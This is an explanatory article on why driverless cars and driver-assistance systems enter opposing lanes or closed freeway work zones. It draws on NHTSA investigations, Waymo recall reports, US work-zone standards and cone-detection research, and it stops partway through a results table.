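# Why self-driving cars drive the wrong way or into closed work zones, and how such errors are found and fixed

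## How a self-driving car decides where it may drive

On 18 May 2026, seven driverless Waymo robotaxis drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area and into active construction, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

A self-driving car uses an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that can do all of the driving without a human driver, within stated limits. The system must continually determine both where the car can fit and where it is allowed to drive, which often differ. For example, a car can fit between two cones that close off a lane, and the oncoming lane of a quiet street is usually clear. Sensors can measure the available space directly. It is harder to determine where the car is allowed to drive, because that depends on road markings,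 signs, the law, the time of day and sometimes a person holding a paddle, and the software receives this information in pieces.

### One second of driving

A car going 65 miles an hour covers about 95 feet in a second, and its sensors collect new data many times in that second. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of highway work zones, used a test car that took 20 frames per camera and 20 laser sweeps every second. Companies process the data differently, but Waymo's account on its website is a fair guide to the usual steps. Suppose the car is in the right-hand lane of a freeway at night, and a road crew has closed that lane half a mile ahead.

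A self-driving car first senses its surroundings with lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Radar measures distance and speed and keeps working in rain and fog. Cameras capture colour and lettering, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes them as the sensors that read street signs and traffic lights. Shape and speed help a lot in avoiding collisions but much less in determining where the car may drive. A ROAD CLOSED sign, for example, has the shape of a flat board on a stand, and the prohibition is in its words.

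Perception software then sorts the measurements into objects such as vehicles, pedestrians, signs and cones. Most of the evidence of a temporary closure enters at this step. But a closed lane has to be inferred from several objects and their arrangement, so the software can detect the objects and still miss the closure. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) labels 15 kinds of work-zone object in images from 18 US cities, and notes that a cone in a parking lot does not make a work zone. It also includes a sequence in which a worker holds up a STOP sign and then, as a truck passes, turns it to SLOW. A detector that reported only "worker with sign" would be correct throughout but would miss the change from STOP to SLOW, which the driver needs to know.

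Next the software locates the car on a stored map of lanes, their directions and the permitted connections between them. Satellite positioning can drop out, so the software matches sensor data against the map. The map also supplies most of the standing rules on where the car may drive. Waymo (2020) lists lane lines, speed limits and stop signs in its maps, and describes mapping one-way streets and reversible lanes like those on the Golden Gate Bridge. Mapped directions are valuable because bare asphalt may give no visible clue to which way traffic may legally travel. The map is only as current as its last update, however. Waymo says in the same account that the car's perception software can recognise a closure missing from the map and adjust on the spot, but this describes how the design should work, and Waymo gives no figure for how often it does.

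The software next estimates several paths that each nearby road user might take. Good estimates depend on the rules those road users must follow. If the map has a stop sign on a side street, the software can expect a car there to stop, and can react early if the car is approaching too fast. The same reasoning leads to wrong predictions when a road crew has suspended the usual rules. Other people's driving can also be evidence of where the car may drive. For example, a row of cars merging left for no obvious reason suggests that the right lane ends.

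The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, then compares candidate paths. In the example, it might compare staying in the right lane with merging left now or later. The planner can treat a closure as a hard constraint, which rules out a path whatever its other merits, or as a penalty, a number it weighs against other undesirable things such as hard braking or passing close to another car. If no earlier step has registered the closure, the planner doesn't account for it and rates the right lane highly because it is empty, smooth and on the route.

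Last come steering, braking and acceleration, which turn the chosen path into motion. No new information about permission arrives at this point.

### Separate steps or one model

Software that works through a chain of such steps is modular. Each step passes on a result that people can inspect, such as a list of objects. Engineers do not necessarily write the rules for these steps by hand; Waymo (2021) was already using machine learning in perception, prediction and planning. In an end-to-end model, one trained neural network takes in sensor data and outputs a driving path, with few or no hand-written steps in between.

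Work zones illustrate some criticisms of modular design. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that switches between following the map, the painted lane and the boundary of the work zone. Its rules are easy to inspect, but it depends on picking the right mode, and the engineers who wrote the switching logic could not foresee every layout. The paper also describes a method that groups cones by drawing an outline around them. When there are cones on both sides of the road, this method can draw a single outline around all of them and report that the road is blocked, even though there is a corridor down the middle. Xie and colleagues argue more generally that errors in one module cascade into the next, and that training the whole system jointly reduces this problem.

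Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argued against pure end-to-end models in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't refresh and try again. Waymo competes with companies that build single-model systems, so this is partly a sales argument. Even so, part of the case is sound, because errors can be easier to trace in a modular system. After a modular car drives into a closed lane, an engineer can check whether the closure appeared among the detected objects or in the planner's inputs. A pure end-to-end model may have no such intermediate data to check.

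In practice the two designs overlap. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose parts train together and pass learned internal representations to one another, as in an end-to-end model, but which still outputs objects, road layout and candidate paths in a form people can read. A separate onboard check then examines each path, and Waymo now describes that check as covering traffic law as well as physics. Waymo published the 2025 description five months before the Bay Area entries. The check can enforce a closure only if some part of the software has registered it, so those entries do not show that the check is useless.

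### Driverless systems and driver assistance

Many cars on sale have driver assistance software that can steer and brake, but a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible. SAE International, an engineering body, classifies driving automation in levels from 0 to 5. Assistance that handles both steering and speed is Level 2. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when it asks. A Level 4 system drives within set limits and must stop safely on its own if it cannot continue, so nobody aboard needs to know how to drive. A Level 5 system would do the same without those limits.

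If a Level 2 car heads for a row of cones, the driver should brake, so if the car enters the closed lane, both the software and the driver's supervision have failed. A Level 4 car has no one on board responsible for stepping in, though staff elsewhere can respond to its requests for guidance (remote assistance).

A driverless system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is approved to drive itself. Waymo's recall, for example, covered only the 3,871 systems capable of driverless freeway operation. Xie and colleagues note that such domains normally assume stable lane markings, predictable signs and uniform traffic flow, and that work zones violate all three assumptions. A work zone can also appear inside the domain overnight. The freeway remains approved after the crew sets out its cones, unless the operator has heard about the closure or the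 car recognises it.

### How a work zone is laid out

US road crews work from a national manual. Its sixth part, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023) from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), defines a work zone as extending from the first warning sign or flashing vehicle light to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last traffic-control device. Many of its dimensions are guidance that engineers adapt to the site, so the figures below describe a textbook closure.

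Advance signs come first. On a freeway with a series of three, the recommended minimum spacings put the first sign 5,140 feet before the point where the road changes, which is nearly a minute's drive at 65 miles an hour. On a slow city street, the signs may be only 100 feet apart.

Then comes the taper, a slanting row of cones or drums that moves traffic out of the closing lane. Its minimum length *L*, in feet, depends on the width *W* of the closed strip in feet and the speed *S* in miles an hour, usually the posted limit:

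- at 45 mph or more, *L* = *W* × *S*
- at 40 mph or less, *L* = *W* × *S*² / 60

A 12-foot lane on a 65 mph freeway therefore needs a taper at least 780 feet long, or about eight seconds' driving. Past the taper, a straight line of the same channelizing devices, such as cones, drums and panels, separates the open lanes from the closed one. The manual limits the spacing in feet to the speed limit in mph along the taper and to twice that number on the straight, so cones on the straight can be 130 feet apart at 65 mph. A car can change lanes through these gaps without touching anything, although human drivers treat the row as a wall.

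An arrow board, a panel of flashing yellow lights, normally stands on the shoulder where the taper begins. The type for fast, busy roads must be legible from a mile away. Crews may use the arrow only for a lane closure on a road with several lanes in one direction. For shoulder work, they may show only a caution pattern, so software that treated every arrow board as a sign of a closed lane would often be wrong.

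A lane shift moves traffic sideways and keeps the lane open. It needs a taper about half as long, and crews may not mark it with an arrow board. The new path may cross the old paint. The manual recommends that crews remove or cover anything that conflicts with the intended path, but on shorter jobs they may leave permanent markings visible and add devices that emphasise the correct path. The car then has two sets of lines in view and must follow the temporary one.

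When traffic in both directions must take turns using a single lane, a flagger often controls each end with an octagonal paddle that reads STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. To release waiting traffic, the flagger shows SLOW and waves drivers on with the free hand. Flaggers are not allowed to direct traffic in such a lane with hand movements alone, but uniformed police and emergency responders at an incident are, so software cannot rely on finding a paddle.

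The most drastic change is the crossover. When a crew closes one whole side of a divided highway, a temporary link across the median can carry its traffic onto the opposite carriageway, which both directions then share. The correct path for the diverted traffic runs against the lane's permanent direction. The manual requires crews to cover or remove WRONG WAY signs that no longer apply there. Xie and colleagues recorded their real-world data on a corridor of six to seven kilometres where a full carriageway closure sent all its traffic to the other side.

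### Three errors that can occur separately

A self-driving car can make any one of three errors without the others: driving the wrong way, entering a closed lane, or disobeying people directing traffic. News reports tend not to distinguish between them.

Wrong-way driving is travel against the direction legally in force in that lane at that moment. A car that follows a crossover onto the opposite carriageway is therefore driving correctly. If a reversible lane changes direction and a car stays in it, the car is driving the wrong way, even though the lane markings are the same.

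Closed-lane entry means driving into a temporarily closed lane or ramp, in either direction. The recall report lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones. It does not describe any of the cars driving against traffic. A car that missed a crossover and continued straight into the closed lanes would make the same kind of error, even though it was traveling in the road's normal direction.

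A car that drives past a flagger's STOP paddle disobeys someone with authority over the road, even if its lane is open and it is heading the right way. Where both directions take turns using a single lane, the car is also driving the wrong way, because the lane is reserved for oncoming traffic at that moment. Software that handles lane direction perfectly could still make this mistake, because the information it needs is in the flagger's signal.

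Any of these errors can begin at more than one step in the software.

| Processing step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Sensing | A truck ahead hides the signs, or rain obscures them. |
| Object detection | The software finds the cones but does not conclude that the lane is closed. |
| Locating the car on the stored map | The position is right, but the map still has the lane open or holds its old direction. |
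| Predicting other road users | The software expects normal rules and misjudges traffic that is following temporary ones. |
| Choosing a path | The closure never reaches the planner, or another cost outweighs it. |
| Steering and braking | The car accurately follows a path that it should not have chosen. |

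## Why wrong-way driving cannot simply be forbidden in software

Waymo's driverless cars have driven against traffic, and Tesla owners allege that their driver assistance software has done the same. In some of these cases, nobody mentioned roadworks. Of the errors a self-driving car can make about where it may drive, this one looks like the easiest to rule out, because the car carries a map of the lanes and their directions.

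### What "obvious" means

A violation is obvious if a competent driver would recognise it at a glance. This standard resembles one in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), a letter to Waymo about collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

How obvious an error looks to people is weak evidence of how hard it was for software to avoid. An onlooker sees a car already facing a row of headlights, but the software had to choose its path some seconds earlier, when the only clues may have been a few cones and a sign. The onlooker also only has to notice that something is wrong, while the planner has to find a correct path. A police officer can tell that a car is on the wrong side without working out which of several conflicting signs it should have followed. Conversely, some things that are hard for people are easy for a self-driving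 car, such as measuring the distance to the car ahead to within inches, which lidar does routinely and no driver can do by eye.

People who share the road with a driverless car can still reasonably expect it to avoid errors that any competent driver would avoid. But knowing that an error is obvious doesn't show which step failed or whether the repair is simple.

### The Phoenix traffic stop

Shortly after 11 a.m. on 19 June 2024, a Phoenix police officer saw an empty Waymo travelling east in the westbound lanes beside roadworks. He switched on his lights, and the car drove off through the intersection. According to dispatch records that Putman cites in *BWC*, the car drove into oncoming traffic, ran a red light and "freaked out". It stopped in a parking lot. At the driver's window, an automated voice connected the officer to a Waymo support worker, who promised to review the video.

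Waymo told The Independent, in *Nobody’s home*, that the car had "encountered inconsistent construction signage" and briefly entered an oncoming lane, which the company described as unoccupied. Waymo said the car was blocked from returning to the correct lane for about 30 seconds, then drove forward a short distance to clear the intersection and pulled into the next available parking lot. The company said the traffic stop lasted about a minute.

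In both accounts the car was on the wrong side, but they differ on why it drove away. The officer saw it take off after he had signalled it to stop, while Waymo says it was getting out of an intersection. It is also unclear what blocked the way back. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police*, which places the incident at 7th and Osborn Road, reports Waymo saying that the officer had blocked the car. Heise's *Wrong-way driver* says the signs blocked it. The part of Waymo's statement quoted in The Independent fits either version.

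Nobody received a citation. The dispatch record reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER", although Phoenix police told FOX 10 Phoenix that they can cite Waymo.

"Inconsistent signage" describes the road but does not explain how the software responded to it. The car may have interpreted a sign as directing it across the centre line, or it may have found no consistent route and taken the empty lane. These faults would need different repairs, and none of the published accounts includes the data needed to tell which one occurred.

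The half-minute after the car entered the lane matters as much as the entry, because by then the car had no good option. Staying put would leave it in a lane meant for oncoming traffic, and going forward would take it further on the wrong side and, according to the police, through a red light. A rule against entering the lane would have been useful earlier, but it would not have specified how to leave.

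### Tempe and Austin

Two months later, on Friday, 23 August, another Waymo got into trouble at an intersection a few miles away, near Arizona State University (Buono, 2024, *Self-driving car filmed driving the wrong way down Tempe road*). Emmie Wuest, who was driving towards the car, told The State Press (*Waymo vehicles*, 2024) that it was trying to turn left when the light went red, and that it carried on into oncoming traffic. There was a passenger inside. Waymo's statement to KPHO (*Women scream as self-driving Waymo car heads into oncoming traffic toward them*, 2024) also says the light changed while the car was in the intersection, but says the car then rerouted by turning right and cleared the intersection safely within a minute. In both accounts, the trouble began inside the intersection, when the car could no longer follow its original plan. The State Press mentions rain and heavy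 traffic, but no roadworks.

A video from 15 December 2025 shows a Waymo on the wrong side of a frontage road beside Interstate 35 in Austin, according to The Washington Times (2025). Oncoming drivers slowed to a halt. Landymore, in *Waymo Spotted Driving Wrong Way Down Busy Street*, describes the car flashing its hazard lights, then signalling one way and turning the other, into a gas station. Landymore quotes a company statement that expresses commitment to safety but gives no cause, so the case offers little evidence beyond the fact that wrong-way driving still happened in late 2025.

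### What federal investigators have found

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the Phoenix officer made his stop. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) opened investigation PE24016 on 13 May 2024, covering an estimated 444 vehicles and 22 incidents. Seventeen of the incidents were crashes, and none involved a reported injury. Companies had reported most of the crashes under the agency's Standing General Order, which requires them to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The agency learned from publicly available reports that cars had driven in opposing lanes or entered construction zones.

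Ten days later the list had grown to 31. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) itemises them, with links to social media posts for those that no company report covered. One car had driven in an opposing lane in San Francisco while overtaking vulnerable road users (a term that includes pedestrians and cyclists). Another had used an opposing lane while trying to enter traffic, and a third had driven on an unpaved area during roadworks. The agency asked Waymo to explain the software's decision-making in each case and supply renderings of its planned paths.

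The investigation ended on 25 July 2025, after 14 months, with no further action. *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* says NHTSA had 367 reports by then, 109 of them crashes and one with an injury. *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025) says the agency cited its analysis of the data and two Waymo recalls, one concerning poles and similar objects and the other chains, gates and similar barriers. Neither recall concerned travel against traffic. Closing the case meant that NHTSA saw no need to go further on the evidence it had. It was not a finding that Waymo had fixed wrong-way driving, and the Austin video came less than five months later.

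Tesla's case is different because its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Level 2 driver assistance. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened investigation PE25012, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles. It listed 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes with a total of 23 injuries. The most common types of incident were red-light violations and moves into opposing lanes.

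NHTSA counted 2 crash reports under the Standing General Order, 18 complaints and 2 media reports of the opposing-lane type. They allege that cars entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double-yellow lines while going straight, or tried to turn into a road past wrong-way signs. Some complaints allege several kinds of violation, so the agency warns against adding its categories together. Because these are allegations and the filing gives no mileage, it can't be used to work out how often FSD makes these errors.

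The driver is supposed to catch such errors, so NHTSA is examining whether the software leaves enough time to do so. In some of the reported lane changes, the driver had little warning or chance to intervene.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 crash reports as of 3 December 2025, covering every kind of violation under investigation. In it, NHTSA asks Tesla what the software perceived in each crash and whether this conflicted with its map data. In January 2026 Tesla told the agency that it still had to review 8,313 records manually, at about 300 a day, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most answers to 23 February. NHTSA and Tesla then held a series of meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*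 (2026). In October 2026 UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) still listed the investigation among NHTSA's actions on Tesla and mentioned no upgrade, recall or closure.

This investigation is easily confused with another Tesla investigation, EA26002, which NHTSA did upgrade in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. EA26002 covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns reduced visibility. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* says it examines whether the software recognises that glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warns the driver. Electrek also lists the traffic-violation investigation separately.

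### The argument for an absolute ban

Double-yellow lines and wrong-way signs are permanent features of a road, and in the cases where Tesla owners describe crossing or passing them, a flat prohibition looks very attractive. The argument for one goes like this:

1. The stored map gives the direction of every lane.
2. The car knows which lane it is in.
3. Driving in an opposing lane is never right.
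4. So the software can forbid it.

A software ban on wrong-way driving would be a hard constraint that rules out any path entering a lane against its mapped direction. This would have almost no drawbacks on an ordinary street with an up-to-date map, so the idea deserves serious consideration.

The first premise holds for most lanes most of the time, but it fails where a lane's direction changes by the hour. On 17 March 2026 a Waymo in downtown Houston tried to turn west into a reversible lane that was then running east, as the company confirmed in a statement quoted in Hoodline's *Driverless Waymo Tries Wrong-Way HOV Move, Snarls Downtown Houston* (2026). A map can include a timetable for such a lane, but the timetable will be wrong on days when the city departs from it. Road crews can also reverse a lane overnight, before anyone has updated the map.

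A ban on wrong-way driving could cause a dangerous error at a crossover. Suppose a car arrives at one with last week's map. The path between the cones is the only correct one, but it leads into lanes that the map gives to oncoming traffic, so the planner discards it. The car can then only stop in a live freeway lane or carry straight on into the closed carriageway, where the crew is working.

The second premise treats knowing the car's position as the same as knowing its lane. If a crew has shifted traffic sideways by a lane's width, a correctly positioned car may be across the mapped centre line, and the software would count it as being in the opposing lane even if it knew the car's exact position. At intersections, painted lane lines often stop at the edge, so the car has to work out which lane its turn will end in. Several of the Tesla complaints describe errors during or just after a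 turn.

When roadwork closes one lane of a two-lane road, flaggers may have the two directions take turns using the open lane. Drivers whose lane is closed should enter the lane that normally carries oncoming traffic once the flagger releases them. A car with an absolute ban on driving in that lane would stay stopped at the front of the queue.

A delivery truck blocking one side of a narrow street is a more ordinary case. Human drivers wait for a gap, cross the centre line for a few seconds and pull back in. NHTSA plainly accepts that a driverless car may sometimes do the same. In its June 2024 letter, it asked Waymo how it defines the conditions for using opposing lanes where a car should not travel "when a normal travel lane is unobstructed", and it set out to investigate "inappropriately" driving in them. The San Francisco car on NHTSA's list had also been overtaking someone. Whether such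 a manoeuvre is good driving or a violation depends on how far the car goes, how fast, and what is coming the other way, and a map of lane directions contains none of that.

I think the argument seems plausible because it uses "direction" in two senses, neither of which makes both the first and third premises true. If "direction" means the permanent direction on the map, the first premise is mostly true, but the third is false because crossovers and flaggers routinely send traffic against that direction. If it means the direction legally in force at that moment, the third premise is nearly true, with the blocked street as the main exception, but the first is false because a stored map may not show the direction currently in force.

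A ban works only if the software recognises where it applies. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA lists two causes for its cars entering freeway construction zones: the software prioritised avoiding other hazards, and it failed to recognise the zone. A strict ban could help with the first cause but not the second. Similarly, a wrong-way ban would not stop a car that mistakes an opposing lane for its own.

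### A ban with exceptions

A ban that allows exceptions can keep most of the benefit of an absolute one. The software would keep the car out of the opposing lane by default, and let it enter only at low speed and only with positive evidence that the lane is open to it. A flagger's SLOW paddle and wave would count as evidence, as would a continuous line of cones leading across the centre line, but an empty lane would not. To pass a stopped truck, the car would need to detect that the opposing lane beyond the truck was clear for long enough to get past and return.

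Low speed helps because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Under firm braking of 15 feet per second squared, a car stops in about 16 feet from 15 mph and about 145 feet from 45 mph, not counting reaction time.

It also changes how sure the car needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that the lane really is open to it, *H* the expected harm of entering when it isn't, and *S* the harm of sitting still when it could have gone. Going is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *H* is less than *p* × *S*, which works out as

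*p* > *H* / (*H* + *S*)

If wrongly entering is 99 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the car should be more than 99% sure that entering is right before it does so. If driving slowly cuts that ratio to 19, the car needs to be only more than 95% sure. These numbers are invented, and real software need not calculate anything like this, but the two conditions belong together because a slow car can reasonably act on somewhat weaker evidence.

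This reply works well for flaggers and blocked streets. It works less well for the crossover, where traffic may be moving at close to freeway speed and a car going 15 mph is a hazard to the truck behind it. The software couldn't rely on low speed for safety there, so it would need much stronger evidence, such as an unbroken row of cones, other vehicles taking the same route, or advance notice of the closure. The exception also might not have prevented the Phoenix entry, because if the signs there did contradict each other, one of them may have looked like permission.

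Cars get stuck because they wait whenever they lack enough evidence to go, including many times when a person would have seen that it was fine. Cars running the same software tend to get stuck in the same places. NHTSA's list of Waymo incidents includes a detour near a San Francisco freeway on-ramp where cars blocked the road or stopped inside the coned area, and the post it links to describes a line of them.

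A self-driving car that stops in the road usually just delays other people, but it can also block emergency crews. In early 2026 a stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance crew responding to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer moved it. Christa Stedman told Axios that the blockage was resolved quickly and did not significantly affect patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). I know of no evidence that a lane-direction rule caused this blockage, but a stricter rule would leave more cars stopped where they block others.

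Operators therefore have good reason to design cars that avoid blocking traffic, but doing so carries a risk. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The description of the defect also mentions features that Waymo had built to keep its cars from holding up buses.

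## Detecting cones and recognising a closed lane

A rule against entering closed lanes works only once the software has recognised that a lane is closed. Often the best evidence it has is a row of small, widely spaced orange cones.

Software can detect that a solid object about 70 centimetres tall stands at a certain spot in such a row, classify that object as a cone rather than, say, a fire hydrant, and recognise that the row closes the right-hand lane from a certain point onwards. Detection and classification concern single objects, while recognising a closure depends on how the objects are arranged and what that arrangement requires drivers to do.

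Some driverless cars need little more than detection and classification to handle cones. *Lightweight LiDAR-Based Cone Detection Framework Using Random Forest for Formula Student Driverless* (2026) describes software for a student racing car. It groups laser returns into clusters, and a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, labels each cluster as a cone or something else. The developers trained it on 1,867 hand-labelled clusters and kept another 504 for testing. Cones on a race course mark out the track, so the software doesn't have to work out what they mean.

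Road crews use cones to close lanes, but Caltrans' *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* (2026), a chapter of California's road manual, also allows cones to divide opposing traffic or to separate two open lanes running in the same direction. A detector could find and label every cone correctly and still produce much the same list for a closed lane as for an open lane beside a divider. To tell the two apart, the software needs other evidence, such as the slant of the taper, an arrow board or a truck parked behind the row.

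### The Bay Area entries of 18 May 2026

Seven Waymos entered closed freeway lanes on 18 May. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes the cones as marking a closure in the adjacent lane, so the cars were next to the closure before they entered it. The closures may also have had signs and lights. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) quotes a passenger who remembers signs, lights and cones from a Highway 101 ride that month.

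Waymo gave the causes as failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly prioritising other hazards. It used the same wording in the first version of the report, sent to NHTSA on 17 June, and in the amended version of 2 July. Waymo did not break the causes down by car in either version, so anywhere from none to all of the seven could have involved a recognition failure. It was more definite about the six events in Phoenix in April, writing that its cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs.

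### Why avoiding every cone does not keep a car out

A cone is a poor physical barrier. Caltrans requires cones to be made of material that a vehicle can hit without damage, and says that the larger drums "give the appearance of being formidable obstacles". Both work because drivers understand what they mean. A planner that treats each cone only as an object to steer around may find plenty of room to drive between them.

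Some states recommend smaller gaps between cones than FHWA's national manual does. Caltrans caps the spacing at 50 feet on tapers and 100 feet on straight sections. Washington Administrative Code's *Tapers* (2011) gives an even lower figure for fast roads.

| Maximum spacing at 65 mph | Taper | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| FHWA | 65 ft (20 m) | 130 ft (40 m) |
| Caltrans | 50 ft (15 m) | 100 ft (30 m) |
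| Washington Administrative Code | 40 ft (12 m) | 80 ft (24 m) |

The California figures are the relevant ones for the Bay Area, though Waymo's report doesn't give the spacing at the sites.

A car about 2 metres wide doesn't get the benefit of the full 30 metres, because it travels almost parallel to the row. If its path crosses the row at an angle *θ*, a gap of length *g* gives it an opening of *g* × sin *θ*. A car of width *w* therefore fits through if

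sin *θ* > *w* / *g*

To pass through California's 30-metre gaps between cones, a car needs a minimum angle of just under 4 degrees. At 65 mph, a car at that angle moves sideways at about 1.9 metres per second and crosses a lane in two seconds, which is a brisk lane change. At 35 mph, the same path is a gentle lane change. Requiring half a metre of clearance on each side raises the minimum angle only to about 6 degrees.

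Waymo describes seven cars driving between cones, which suggests that the software had located at least some of the cones as obstacles. A 2-metre-wide car crossing the row at 5 degrees covers 23 metres of it, so if the cones were 30 metres apart, a car that ignored them would hit one about three times in four. The evidence is weak, because Waymo doesn't give the cars' speeds or angles or say whether any clipped a cone. Several cars may also have used the same unusually wide gap.

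Crews can make a row of cones harder to drive through by placing the cones closer together. On shorter jobs where lane markings are missing or conflict with the cones, Caltrans recommends gaps of no more than 25 feet. A car would have to cross such a row at about 15 degrees, which is far too sharp a turn at freeway speed but possible for a slow car. This spacing takes four times as many cones on straight sections.

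The software could instead close the gaps by joining neighbouring cones with an imaginary fence, but it is difficult to determine which cones to join. Suppose there is one open lane, 3.7 metres wide, with cones every 30 metres along both sides. For any cone away from the ends of its row, the nearest cone is across the lane, at most 16 metres away, while the next cone on its own side is 30 metres away. A rule that joined nearest neighbours would put fences across the only open lane.

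Sahu and colleagues train models to predict the work-zone boundary directly. In their dataset, each boundary is a smooth curve (a cubic polynomial) with a start and an end, and the labels also include lanes and a path for the car to drive. The scenes cover merges, exits, detours and forks, with boundaries made from nine kinds of object. This is much closer to recognising a closure than a list of cones is, because the curve shows where the edge of the work zone runs and the driving path shows which side of it is open.

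### What hides a closure

Cones are hard to detect with lidar at a distance. Xie and colleagues recorded WorkIng, their highway work-zone dataset, with a lidar that has 128 channels covering 40 degrees vertically. If the channels were evenly spaced, two or three would hit a freeway cone of the minimum height (28 inches, or 71 centimetres) at 50 metres. Only one or two would hit it at 100 metres, and at 200 metres all of them could miss it. In the daytime recordings, a labelled barrier had 89 laser returns on average, compared with 481 for a car, even though most labelled barriers were within 50 metres.

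Cameras have the same trouble with small objects, and darkness makes it worse. Caltrans requires the reflective bands on cones on state highways to be visible from 1,000 feet at night, about ten seconds away at 65 mph. But that requirement is based on what a person with 20/20 vision can see with high-beam headlights, so it doesn't guarantee that a camera and its software will detect the cone at that distance. FHWA recommends closing lanes on busy roads at off-peak times and suggests considering night work, but warns that traffic often moves faster at night, when visibility is worse.

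A truck ahead can hide the cones from a self-driving car. If the car is two seconds behind and the truck changes lanes at the last moment, the software has about two seconds to interpret what the truck was blocking. In half of the simulated work-zone designs by Xie and colleagues, a vehicle directly ahead obscures the signs and barriers.

Signs could show whether a lane is closed, but many of them are rare. Ghosh and colleagues labelled 8,242 temporary signs in their ROADWork dataset and found 62 kinds of picture and 360 wordings. In their tests, an existing text-reading model read 56% of the words correctly overall, but only 13% on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping the signs out and doubling their size raised the figure for small signs to about 35%. Damage caused errors even close up, as when the model read a defaced KEEP RIGHT sign as "Keep Bight".

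### What training on work zones achieved

Software trained on very few images of work zones is bad at finding the objects in them. Ghosh and colleagues showed this in 2024 with 7,416 images. They took about a third with an iPhone while driving around Pittsburgh and selected the rest from a company's road-inspection videos. People labelled every object by category and checked the outlines.

Two open-vocabulary models, which look for whatever objects a user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2 in average precision. A more conventional model, Mask R-CNN, scored 29.9 after training on ROADWork images. Pasting extra copies of objects into the training images raised this to 30.4 but made the model worse at finding small objects.

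Average precision measures how well a detector finds objects without raising false alarms. The detector draws an outline around each suspected object and gives it a confidence score. An outline counts as correct if it overlaps the human-drawn one enough. Accepting less confident detections usually finds more real objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over the range from finding none of the objects to finding all of them. A detector that found half the cones with no false alarms but never found the rest would score about 50 out of 100.

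The score here is also an average over object types and over increasingly strict overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that the model misses 70% of cones. The same model scored 48 when only 50% overlap was required. That figure is arguably more useful, because a driver doesn't need the exact outline of a cone. The results by size are less encouraging. The model scored 44 on large objects and 16 on small ones, and an object that will matter in five seconds usually looks small.

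The peer-reviewed version of *ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) again reported that general-purpose models failed on work zones. Detectors have improved since the paper's first version. Xie and colleagues trained a newer detector, Mask DINO, on the same images and scored 38.0, then raised the score to 43.2 by adding simulated images.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried to recognise whole work zones. They counted an image as a work zone if it contained at least three work-zone objects, of at least two types, covering at least 10% of the image. This rule found 411 images in one large driving dataset when used with the trained detector, and 85% of them were work zones. With the better of the open-vocabulary models, it found 32 images, about half of which were work zones.

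That rule is good for searching an archive but would be a poor way to keep cars out of a closed lane. A distant row of identical cones fails both of its conditions, because the row has only one type of object and covers very little of the picture. Even when the rule classifies an image correctly, it doesn't identify which lane is closed.

The team also trained a model to predict a drivable path through each scene. Three-quarters of its paths were within half a degree of the human driver's. In one sequence the model first predicted a path that would have hit work-zone objects, then corrected it when the car got closer. It also failed in heavily blocked work zones.

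### Day, night, cameras and lidar

ROADWork's images come from single cameras, and nearly all were taken by day. Xie and colleagues published the WorkIng dataset in October 2026 to fill this gap. They drove with a lidar and six cameras through a German motorway work zone, covering 19 kilometres by day and 13 by night, and people labelled more than 12,000 frames in three dimensions. They also built simulated work zones with signs, cones and lane markings that follow six sets of national or regional standards.

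The team compared three detectors, one using lidar, one using cameras and one using both. Their scores are again average precision, from 0 to 1, but here a detection counts if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre. The general driving data come from an earlier dataset recorded with similar sensors. All the tests used real recordings from the work zone.

| Training data | Lidar (day / night) | Cameras (day / night) | Both (day / night) |
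|---|---|---|---|
| Work zone only | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
| General driving only | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.24 |
| Simulation only | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.19 |
| Work zone and general driving | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.82 |
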